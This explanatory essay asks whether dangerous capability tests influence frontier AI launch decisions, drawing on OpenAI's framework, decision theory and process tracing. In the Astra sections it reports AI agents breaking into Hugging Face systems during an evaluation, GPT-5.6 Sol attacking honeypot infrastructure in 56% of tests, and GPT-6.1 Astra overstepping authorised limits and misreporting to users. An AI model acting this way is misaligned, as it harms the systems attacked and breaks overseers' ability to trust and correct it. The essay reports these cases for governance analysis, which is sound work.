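# How to tell whether dangerous capability tests shaped an AI launch or only approved it afterwards

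## How do dangerous capability tests feed into an AI launch decision?

Before releasing a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time), its developer tests it for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. Testers check, for example, whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon or could itself break into well-defended computer systems. The developer then decides whether to release the model and under what conditions. At launch, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, the tests and the safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering out misuse, monitoring what it does or restricting who may use it.

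A system card normally describes a model that the developer has already decided to release. Readers therefore learn that the developer considered the launch acceptable, and often much about the test results. They seldom learn whether worse results would have changed the decision.

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in safety tests. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, welcomed the move. But he added, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made", and called for independent oversight rather than relying solely on a company's voluntary process. A decision to launch is even harder to interpret than a decision to stop, because a launch looks much the same from outside whether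 or not the tests influenced it.

### What the tests measure

A dangerous capability test measures what a model can do, whether or not it would do it for an ordinary user. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, testers try to match what a determined attacker could get out of the model. They use its highest settings, give it the best supporting software available and work with a version that hardly ever refuses. Techniques for drawing out a model's abilities keep improving, so OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

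Some of these tests run automatically, and OpenAI decides in advance what score on them would signal a possible problem. Others, which OpenAI calls deep dives, take more work because specialists attack the model, biologists run laboratory studies, or an outside organisation makes its own assessment.

OpenAI used both automated tests and expert work to assess the cybersecurity abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this set than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws in the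 process. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a complete attack that ran commands on the host computer after someone opened an HTML file. The expert work is more informative than the perfect score because the level of danger OpenAI was trying to detect concerns unknown flaws, and ExploitBench covers only known ones.

An alignment test measures how a model behaves, for example whether it deceives users or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI ran one on Astra too. During a hacking evaluation earlier in the summer, agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and added "honeypots", traps that give a model the chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards,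 attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

So Astra had the more dangerous abilities but behaved better by this measure. Both results can affect the same launch. OpenAI's framework first sorts models by ability, then uses behaviour as part of the evidence that an able model will not cause harm on its own initiative. Failures to stay within authorised limits and report accurately to the user led to the September decision that Barez welcomed. These are alignment failures, so the decision is weak evidence about how OpenAI uses the results of dangerous capability tests.

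### Frameworks and thresholds

The Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which abilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in September 2023, and California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. The contents vary a good deal, and only nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting a deployment.

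Most frameworks centre on thresholds, which are levels of ability or risk that trigger a stated action. OpenAI sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of the three areas it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

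A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it. Under the framework, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards at the Critical level must achieve.

These thresholds are written descriptions, and no test score is equivalent to one. An automated result can suggest that a model has crossed a threshold, but OpenAI's reviewers make what the company calls a holistic judgment on all the evidence, including how far they trust the tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for California and European Union law, adds that the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out. Reviewers therefore have considerable discretion, in either direction, when deciding whether a score means that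 a model has crossed a threshold.

### From training to system card

A developer can test early versions of a model while it is still in training, long before announcing a launch. OpenAI's framework provides for this when forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. For example, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still under development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The announcement came almost four weeks before the public could use the model.

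Tests on the version intended for release come next. Under the framework, every covered model goes through the automated tests before deployment, and staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. Further evaluation of Astra strengthened the August finding, and on 1 September OpenAI said the model met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI's policy is to start work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding, so this work overlaps with testing. This is sensible, but makes it harder to tell whether a test result led to a safeguard, since work on the safeguard may have started before the result. Staff describe the safeguards, their measured effectiveness and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. Astra's measurements included a set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help. Astra refused 91.5% of them,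 compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Internal review and the launch decision follow. Before the public launch there is a smaller internal one, when the developer's own staff start to use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. For Astra, the company had already introduced an alignment evaluation before internal use, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "blocking".

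A company can announce a model before releasing it, and can release it in stages. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra would be available soon. Two days later it released the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The system card also came out on 3 September, but OpenAI (2026) logged changes to it on 22 September, when it added results from updated alignment tests, and again on 29 September. Anyone who wants to know what the company disclosed at launch has to account for these edits.

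Outsiders see the end of this sequence far better than the middle:

| Step | What outsiders can usually see |
| --- | --- |
| Training | Little, unless the developer announces something such as a pause |
| Tests on early versions | Little at the time, unless the developer volunteers it, as OpenAI did on 7 August |
| Tests on the final version | The results that the developer chooses to publish, mostly in the system card |
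| Safeguards | General descriptions and some measurements |
| Internal review | The rules for it, where the framework gives them, but not the reports or the discussion |
| Decision | The outcome and the developer's stated reasons |
| Announcement | Everything in it |
| Release | The date and the groups that get access |
| System card | The full text, including later edits |

The review and the decision would show most directly whether a test result mattered. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports its reviewers receive, their decision and their reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary. OpenAI is also meant to publish its reasoning for the deployment decision, though it may shorten or redact it.

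A few outside groups have recently begun working closer to the evidence behind a launch. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors who work in a secure environment on its premises, under rules that also cover discussions with employees. OpenAI says they assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their work may not cover how the company's leaders weighed the evidence.

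### Who decides

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, gives three bodies a role in the decision. One is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, which reads the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while reducing the risk.

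The recommendation then goes to OpenAI Leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership may accept or reject the recommendation, and it makes every final decision, including whether to launch and how much remaining risk to accept. It can also decide without the advisory group taking part. Under the framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

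The board of directors sits above both. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

On paper, a bad test result leads to a recommendation, and only the chief executive or the board can change the launch in response. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards suffice, it considers the test results and also the risk that other companies' models already pose. Two models with the same results could therefore get different recommendations depending on what competitors had released.

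Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework still appears to be in force, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a version 3 by early December 2026. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 did not replace version 2, and refers readers to it for the details of deployment decisions. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach when it announced the newer document. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" the framework, which Constantin (2026) reported as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants before large training runs when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in late September.

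At Amazon, the team that builds the model responds first. According to the policy text that METR reproduces, when evaluations show that a frontier model has crossed a critical capability threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards".

### How a review can end

The simplest outcome is a launch as planned. If a model's automated scores stay below the levels OpenAI set in advance, the advisory group may conclude that the model has not reached a threshold and recommend nothing further.

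The developer can also launch with added safeguards, delay the launch, restrict access to some users or some abilities, or not release the model at all. Developers often combine these options. For example, OpenAI said that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, and it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI warned customers that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and it estimated that its expanded internal monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

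The Preparedness Framework does not include refusing to release a model among the recommendations it lists for the advisory group. The closest is a finding that the safeguards fall short, with advice on what would make them sufficient. Similarly, under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model if too much risk remains, unless further measures reduce that risk. A model that is never released may therefore start out as a delayed one, and outsiders may be unable to tell which it is for some time.

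## What counts as a test result influencing a launch?

A test result influences a launch if a different result would have led the developer to decide differently. If the developer would have made the same decision whatever the test found, the result can only ratify the launch, meaning that the developer uses it to justify that decision.

This definition of influence follows the philosopher David Lewis's account of causal dependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis held that one event depends on another if it would happen if the other happened, and would not happen if the other did not. Here, the launch decision is the event that may depend on the test result. Nobody can directly observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the test result had been different.

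It makes more sense to limit "a different result" to results that seemed possible when the test began. Almost any company would presumably hold back a model if a test showed that releasing it would certainly cause a catastrophe, so if every imaginable result counted, nearly every test would have influence. If a developer expected a score between 40 and 80 and would have launched at any score in that range, the test had no influence, even if a score of 100 would have stopped the launch.

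Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, conceded that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails. One well-known problem is backup causes. Suppose a bad result leads a company to postpone a launch, but a shortage of computing power would have forced the same postponement a day later. On a strict reading of that analysis, the result had no influence, since the launch would have been postponed anyway. That is the right answer for someone who wants to know whether tests change what reaches the public, but it is unfair to a company whose staff did act on the result.

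### Whether, when, to whom and with which safeguards

A launch decision covers whether to release the model, when, to whom, and with which safeguards. A test result can influence any one of these without influencing the others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly lists adding technical protections, restricting access, delaying deployment and investigating further as decisions that test results guide, but it does not list cancelling a release.

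OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of a launch decision that depended on a test result. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two alignment tests.

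The earlier GPT-6 Astra is an example of a possible change in timing. After OpenAI warned in August about the model's hacking ability, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that slower development could delay the release. But the release date was already unclear, so outsiders could not measure a delay. The early limits on who could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities were a change in access, which a company could make without moving the launch date.

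Test results may have influenced the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025 under its ASL-3 measures, a stricter tier of protections than it had used before. A discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes the company's description of this step as "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required those measures. If it would have chosen lighter safeguards had the tests clearly ruled that out, then the safeguards depended on the results, even though no result showed that the model had passed the threshold.

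Safety frameworks are most explicit about this last kind of dependence. METR found that the policies it studied call for tighter security for a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and protections against misuse of the deployed model when it has dangerous abilities. Still, a change in safeguards is a much smaller effect than a change in whether the model launches. Evidence that a developer added a misuse filter because of a test does not show that any result would have stopped the release.

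### When a model passes and ships on time

The hardest case to interpret, and probably the most common, is when a model passes its tests and the developer releases it on the planned day. The unchanged plan does not by itself show that the tests were a formality.

A passed test influenced the decision to launch if a failure would have stopped it, even if the launch would also have gone ahead without the test. Similarly, an engineer who inspects a bridge and finds no cracks leaves it open, as it would have been without an inspection, but the inspection still mattered if the engineer would have closed the bridge after finding cracks.

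A test result can therefore influence a launch without visibly changing the company's plans. A visible change does not prove influence either, because a company that is short of computing power can postpone a launch and attribute the delay to its safety tests.

A launch that turns out badly also doesn't show that the tests only approved it afterwards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that testers may fail to detect an ability, that people may misunderstand its significance, or that other priorities may override accurate results. Only in the last case did the tests clearly fail to influence the launch. A developer could be ready to act on its test results and still release a dangerous model because the tests missed something.

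### A worked example

The value of information is a standard measure of what a test contributes to a decision. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes it as the expected benefit of learning something unknown, for example through a lower chance of making the wrong decision.

Suppose a developer thinks that a new model is 95% likely to be safe and 5% likely to be dangerous. Launching a safe model gains 10, launching a dangerous one loses 100, and not launching gains nothing. The units are arbitrary. Launching without a test is then worth, on average:

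0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Now suppose the developer has a perfect test and obeys it. It launches if the model is safe and holds the model back if it is dangerous, which is worth:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5

So the test adds 5. If the developer would launch whatever the result, the launch is still worth 4.5 and the test adds nothing, however accurate it is. But 95% of the time, a developer that acts on the result does the same thing as one that ignores it.

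A test still has value when the model passes, because analysts calculate that value before anyone knows the result. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs* applies the method to chemical toxicity testing. It compares the best decision on current information with the decisions people would make if they knew the risk, averaged over every possible level of risk.

If a dangerous model would instead cause a loss of 400, launching without a test is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 400 = −10.5, which is worse than not launching. A sensible developer would hold the model back by default and launch only if it passed. The perfect test again brings the value to 9.5, but it now adds the whole 9.5, because the developer wouldn't launch without it. Once the loss exceeds 190, the default switches from launching to holding back, and the result that changes the decision switches from a failure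 to a pass.

Real tests are imperfect. Consider one that never fails a safe model but misses half of the dangerous ones:

| What the developer does | Value if a dangerous launch loses 100 | Value if a dangerous launch loses 400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never launches | 0 | 0 |
| Launches whatever the test finds | 4.5 | −10.5 |
| Obeys a perfect test | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Obeys a test that misses half of the dangerous models | 7 | −0.5 |

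The weaker test is still useful if the potential loss is 100, but at 400, even a model that passes is too likely to be dangerous to launch. A developer that accepted these numbers would then not launch after either result, so the test could not influence its decision. If a developer launches anyway and cites the pass, it has either assumed a smaller loss or treated the pass as stronger evidence than it is.

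The loss also depends on whose losses are counted, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. A developer that counts only its own losses might use 100 where the public would use 400. The developer would then see the test as a possible reason to stop the launch, while the public would think the launch was justified only if the model passed.

### What older research found about the use of evidence

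Social scientists studied a similar problem decades before AI developers began testing for dangerous abilities. Governments commissioned a lot of research on their programmes, and researchers wanted to know whether anyone used it. Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, distinguished seven things people meant by "use".

Weiss's problem-solving model is closest to influence. Policymakers face a decision, lack some information, obtain it from research and then choose. Weiss thought this seldom happened, because it requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and clear, timely findings that do not conflict with strong political interests. AI launches meet some of these conditions unusually well. The developer knows a decision is coming, names the people who will make it and commissions tests to inform it. But the findings are often open to interpretation,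 and a bad one conflicts with a strong commercial interest.

Weiss added that when studies did affect decisions directly, the decisions were usually narrow and low-level. If the same holds for AI companies, test results should affect the choice of safeguards more often than the decision to launch. This is only a guess by analogy, because Weiss was writing about social research and government.

Two of Weiss's other meanings are closer to ratification. In political use, people have already taken a position and use research to support it. In tactical use, the findings hardly matter, since an agency may deflect criticism just by pointing out that it is doing research. However, political use can still change an outcome. Weiss observed that research is more likely to make a difference when partisans are ready to fight for it. If a company's safety staff already wanted a delay and a bad test result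 helped them win the argument, the launch depended on the result, even though it didn't change their minds.

In the remaining, more diffuse meanings, research may lead to applications because the knowledge exists, enter a wider exchange among many people working on a problem, gradually change how people think, or form part of the intellectual fashions of its time. Weiss called the gradual change in thinking "enlightenment". It could matter for AI because a developer that finds serious hacking ability in one model may build safeguards for the next model before testing it. Those safeguards would be a response to the old model's results, even though the new model's results changed nothing.

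Feldman and March argued in *Information in organizations as signal and symbol* (1981) that organisations systematically collect more information than they use and still ask for more, partly because using information is a sign of good decision-making. They described organisations that "act first and receive requested information later" (quoted in Eight to Late, *The unspoken life of information in organisations*, 2012). Collecting information reassures colleagues and superiors that the decision was made properly, whether or not the information affected it.

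Feldman and March also gave reasons for unused information that have little to do with appearances. As Eight to Late summarises them, decision-makers expect others to judge their choices with hindsight, so they try to anticipate more outcomes than they can act on. Organisations also collect information to monitor their surroundings, and most of it leads to no action unless something needs correcting. A dangerous capability test that a model passes might be this kind of monitoring. If so, the developer does nothing with the result because nothing is wrong, but would have acted on a worse one.

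A single document can serve several of these purposes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case about whether a model was able to scheme. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Before the review, each member of the review team considered why the company might have published it. Their list included supporting a deployment decision, pre-empting criticism, showing a safety-conscious culture and helping to head off regulation. A company might publish a safety case mainly for its reputation and still have relied on the evidence in it when deciding to launch.

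### Partial influence and sincere mistakes

A test result can influence a launch to different degrees. A bad result might make a delay more likely but not certain, or it might delay the launch by a week when the tests suggested a month was needed. It might also matter only in combination with other factors. For example, OpenAI's advisory group also weighs the risk from competitors' models, so a delay could depend on both a poor result and no competitor having a similar model.

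Sometimes there is no clear moment of decision. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to the American Evaluation Association, Weiss described how people in different offices take small steps that gradually rule out alternatives, and only later recognise that they have made a decision. By the time an AI company's leaders meet to approve a launch, staff may already have reserved the computing power, briefed customers and scheduled the announcement. Weiss also thought policymakers were likely to be more open to new information early in the process than late. If so, tests on an early version of a model have a better chance of influencing its launch than tests on the final version.

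Because this process is gradual, people can easily be wrong about their own reasons. An executive who was set on a launch by March and read reassuring results in April may sincerely believe that the results settled the matter. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) considered it unlikely that people who use research can sharply distinguish the ways they use it. It also endorsed the view that when officials use science, they more often do so to justify an opinion they already hold than to form a new one. Ratification therefore need not involve dishonesty, since someone can sincerely but wrongly say "we launched because the tests were reassuring."

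A company's claim that its leaders "considered" the results is even weaker. According to *Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization*, some definitions count an evaluation as used if someone merely takes in the results, even if this changes neither a decision nor what the person thinks. A launch can meet that standard even if the test results had no influence on it.

Ratification still has some value. The National Research Council pointed out that when people defend a position with evidence, their opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence or leave it unchallenged. Similarly, a developer that publishes test results only to defend a launch gives outsiders something to check, and they may find that the results do not support the launch.

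### Why an unbroken run of approvals settles little

Even a long record of launches may not show whether test results influence them. If a developer has tested 30 models before launch and never blocked one, a critic could say that the tests never matter, but the record alone may not prove that.

A record of 30 launches with none blocked is still compatible with a developer that blocks up to about 10% of launches. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, which here is 3/30, or 10%. A developer that blocked 10% of launches would still approve 30 in a row about 4% of the time (0.9 multiplied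 by itself 30 times).

The 10% is only an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits for caution can backfire when they feed into later decisions. They recommend combining the record with whatever else one knows. For AI launches, it would help most to know how often a dangerous model comes up for launch. If 5% of models are dangerous and the developer always obeys a perfect test, as in the worked example, the developer has about a 21% chance of approving 30 in a row. If only 2% are dangerous, the chance is about 55%. A developer that ignores its tests will always approve all 30, so the record is only weak evidence that a developer ignores its tests, unless dangerous models are fairly common.

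The rule of three also assumes that launches are independent and equally likely to be blocked, and probably neither is true. The same leaders make each decision under the same framework and commercial pressures, so 30 approvals may provide much less information than 30 independent ones would. Models are also becoming more capable, so a developer's record with harmless models may be weak evidence of what it will do with a dangerous one. The count may also omit the most important cases. If a model does badly in early tests and the developer quietly drops it, outsiders will never know that there was a launch to block.

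## How can a single launch be tested for cause and effect?

If a company's past launches don't reveal much, an outsider has to look closely at a single launch. Political scientists have the same problem with wars and revolutions, and many use process tracing, which tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for the evidence that each possible explanation predicts. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) teaches the method with a Sherlock Holmes story, in which the suspects are the explanations and the clues are the evidence. A paper from the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group recommends process tracing for judging whether an intervention contributed to an outcome when the intervention is hard to quantify.

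Mahoney (2012) writes in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* that process tracing can help establish that one event happened, that another happened later, and that the first caused the second. Even the first two can be hard to establish for an AI launch. Collier stresses that the analyst needs a good description of the situation at several specific moments. An analyst can't say that a test result changed a launch plan without knowing what the plan was before the result arrived.

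In a hypothetical launch, a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. On 10 May, testers report that the model is much better at hacking than anyone expected. On 12 May, the company's leaders move the release to 22 June. Did the test result cause the delay?

### The four tests

Van Evera (1997), in *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories*, judges a prediction by its certainty and its uniqueness. A prediction is certain if the predicted trace must appear when the explanation is true. It is unique if no other known explanation predicts the same trace. Both are matters of degree, and combining high and low levels of each gives four kinds of test. Collier classifies the same four tests by whether passing is necessary, sufficient, both or neither for accepting the explanation.

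Passing a straw-in-the-wind test is neither necessary nor sufficient to show cause and effect. For example, a delay in the release after a bad result fits the idea that the result mattered, but software releases are delayed for many reasons, and a company can also respond to a bad result without moving the date. Van Evera thought most predictions in political science were of this kind.

A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing doesn't prove it. Van Evera's example is whether a murder suspect was in the state on the day of the crime. A suspect who was elsewhere is innocent, but being in the state doesn't make anyone guilty. Similarly, a test result can only have shaped a launch decision if the people who made the decision had the result first. If leaders moved the release on 8 May, a result they first heard about on 10 May cannot explain the move. Passing this hoop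 test proves little, because leaders who ignore test results usually receive them too.

Mahoney argues that passing a hoop test supports an explanation more when the test is hard to pass. A test is harder when the evidence it requires would be uncommon even if the explanation were false. If the hacking result delayed the release, the leaders must have changed the date between 10 May and 1 June. Passing this test is stronger evidence for a company that had never before moved a date in the final month than for one that reschedules its releases every week, which would probably have passed by chance.

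Passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient to support a causal claim, but not necessary. Someone holding a smoking gun moments after a shooting is very likely guilty, but a suspect without one may be guilty too. For the invented launch, the smoking gun would be a memo dated 12 May that moves the release to 22 June and gives the hacking result as the reason. Leaders who would have delayed the release anyway would seldom write such a memo.

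They might write one, though, if the real reason was embarrassing. Van Evera describes a similar dispute about a December 1912 meeting between Kaiser Wilhelm II and his military leaders. Some historians treated it as a smoking gun for a German plot to start a major war. Critics replied that the Kaiser often vented by saying things he did not mean. The strength of the evidence depended on how plausible this explanation was.

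People can also disagree about what a missing memo shows. Some historians argue that American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War of 1898 to seize the Philippines. Others doubt this because nobody has found any mention of a conspiracy in the leaders' diaries, private letters or official archives. Believers reply that good conspirators leave no records. Leaders of an AI company can also leave no memo simply because they changed a date in conversation, without meaning to hide their reasons. But Mahoney points out that a missing trace matters more if such traces are normally common. If the company writes down its reasons for every change of date, and its note on this one mentions only marketing, that counts quite heavily against the hacking result having caused the change.

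Passing a doubly decisive test is both necessary and sufficient for accepting an explanation. Van Evera's example is a bank's security camera that records the robbers' faces, which can prove a suspect guilty or innocent. The closest equivalent for a launch would be a complete recording of the only meeting at which the leaders could change the date. If they confirmed 1 June, then heard the result for the first time and delayed the release because of it, the result very probably caused the delay. If they delayed the release before anyone knew the result, the result did not cause the delay. Such evidence is rare, but Collier notes that several tests together can sometimes be as decisive.

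The same clue can serve as a different test depending on what the analyst assumes. In the Holmes story, the killer struck a savage blow, and one of the suspects is timid. A reader who thinks a timid person could never strike such a blow will treat this as a failed hoop test and rule the suspect out. Collier points out that another reader might think it merely unlikely, which makes the suspect's timidity a straw in the wind. In the launch example, a formal test report dated 14 May rules out any influence on a decision made on 12 May only if the leaders hadn't already learned the result, for example in a phone call from a tester on 10 May.

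### The steps between a result and a decision

Mahoney argues that process tracing cannot establish cause and effect without evidence about the steps between them. The reasoning is simple when one event is necessary for another, and a test result that influenced a decision was, by definition, necessary for it.

Suppose the release could slip only if the head of security refused to approve it, and that the head of security would have approved it if the test result had been good. Then a good result would have kept the release from slipping. Both assumptions are easier to check than this conclusion. The company's rules may show whether the release needed this approval, and a draft approval from early May would suggest that the head of security had been ready to give it.

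This argument fails if something else would have delayed the release anyway. For example, if the chief executive was about to postpone it because new chips had not arrived, the refusal was not necessary for the delay.

A company might make the stronger claim that the bad result was enough by itself to delay the launch. For that to be true, the result must have been enough to cause every step the delay required. Suppose the delay also needed the consent of a large customer, which agreed only because its own engineers were behind schedule. The result was then not sufficient, but it could still have been necessary, so evidence against the stronger claim is not always evidence that the result had no influence.

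### What each explanation predicts

The next table lists what an analyst might expect to find after a bad test result. The rival explanation is a shortage of computing power.

| Evidence | If the result influenced the decision | If the result only ratified it | If a shortage of computing power explains it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | The leaders receive the result before they settle the plan, and change the plan soon afterwards | The leaders settle the plan before the result and keep to it | The plan changes when the supply of chips changes |
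| Safeguards | New measures address the ability that the test found | The company uses the measures it had already planned | The company limits how much people can use the model, with no new protection against misuse |
| Records | Staff discuss what a bad result would mean for the launch, and the leaders cite it when they change the plan | The result appears mainly in documents that staff write to explain the launch | Staff discuss capacity, costs and delivery dates |
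| Later behaviour | The release follows a better result or a working safeguard, and similar results for later models bring similar responses | Similar results for later models bring no response | The release follows the arrival of more chips, whether or not anyone repeats the test |

A company might limit a model to a few trusted customers at first because it is worried about hacking, or because it lacks the computing power to serve more. Exactly what the company restricts can help show which. Blocking the model's most advanced hacking abilities for most users, while leaving their other use unlimited, would save little computing power, so it would suggest the company was worried about hacking.

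Wang (2026) argues more generally that the features of an outcome can help an analyst evaluate claims about its cause. A three-week delay could have almost any cause, but a chip shortage is a less plausible explanation if engineers spent those weeks building a filter for the kind of attack the testers had found, and the company released the model the day after the filter worked.

If the model passes its test and the company releases it on time, an analyst can hardly use dates and safeguards to tell the first two columns apart. The analyst would have to rely on any plans staff made for a bad result, and on what happened when another model did badly.

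Van Evera warns against theories that fit every possible observation, because no evidence can count against them. A critic has such a theory if they dismiss every delay as publicity and treat every on-time launch as proof that the company ignores its tests. A company has one too if it presents both delays and on-time launches as signs of careful testing.

Another mistake is to choose a test that is unfair to the explanation. Van Evera notes that a valid explanation can fail a test when some other force hides its effect. If a competitor releases a similar model on 11 May, the company might launch on 1 June despite a dangerous capability result that would have stopped it without the competitor's release. This would show that the result did not stop this launch, but it would be weak evidence about whether such results affect other launches.

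### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

Few real traces are strictly necessary or sufficient, and Collier calls the four categories "a useful heuristic" that analysts should not apply rigidly. A 2019 addendum to Collier's article recommends newer work that places the tests on a continuous scale by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. The formula is easiest to use with odds:

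odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the tests influenced the launch than if they only ratified it. For this calculation, ratification covers every case without influence, including those where a chip shortage caused the delay.

All probabilities below are illustrative. Suppose an analyst, before looking at the evidence, thinks there is a 30% chance that the result influenced the launch. The odds of influence are then 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43.

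The analyst learns that the launch slipped after the bad result. Suppose that this had a probability of 0.6 under influence, since the company could have responded without moving the date, and 0.1 under ratification, since launches sometimes slip for other reasons. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6:

0.43 × 6 = 2.57, which is a probability of 2.57 / 3.57, or 72%

A bad result is about equally likely whether the tests shaped the launch or were only used to approve it afterwards, because the model's capabilities don't depend on whether its developer would act on the result. The bad result alone is therefore not evidence that the tests influenced the launch.

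Next, the analyst learns that the company did not change any safeguard during the delay. Suppose that this had a probability of 0.2 under influence and 0.6 under ratification. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third:

2.57 × 1/3 = 0.86, which is a probability of 0.86 / 1.86, or 46%

The second piece of evidence undid more than half of the increase from the first. Together they doubled the odds of influence, so the analyst should think influence is somewhat more likely than before, but still slightly less likely than not.

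The same formula gives an idea of how powerful each of the four tests is. The analyst in this table again starts at 30%:

| Test | Chance of the trace under influence | Chance of the trace under ratification | Probability of influence if the trace is there | Probability of influence if it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop | 0.98 | 0.8 | 34% | 4% |
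| Smoking gun | 0.2 | 0.01 | 90% | 26% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 95% | 2% |

With these numbers, a smoking gun is very strong evidence of influence, but the analyst would find one only 20% of the time even if the result had influenced the launch. Failing the hoop test would nearly rule out influence, although passing it provides almost no support for influence.

Evidence can also fit an explanation yet count against it, if it fits the alternative better. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, emphasise that evidence supports an explanation only in comparison with a particular rival. Suppose the company publishes a long statement about how carefully its leaders considered the hacking result. If such a statement has a probability of 0.5 under influence and 0.8 under ratification, it should make influence look less likely, even though a company that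 took the result seriously might well publish one.

### Where the numbers come from

The analyst has to guess these probabilities, because nobody has a large set of launches in which the true role of the test results is known. Without one, nobody can count how often delays occur under each explanation. A figure such as 46% can seem much more precise than it is.

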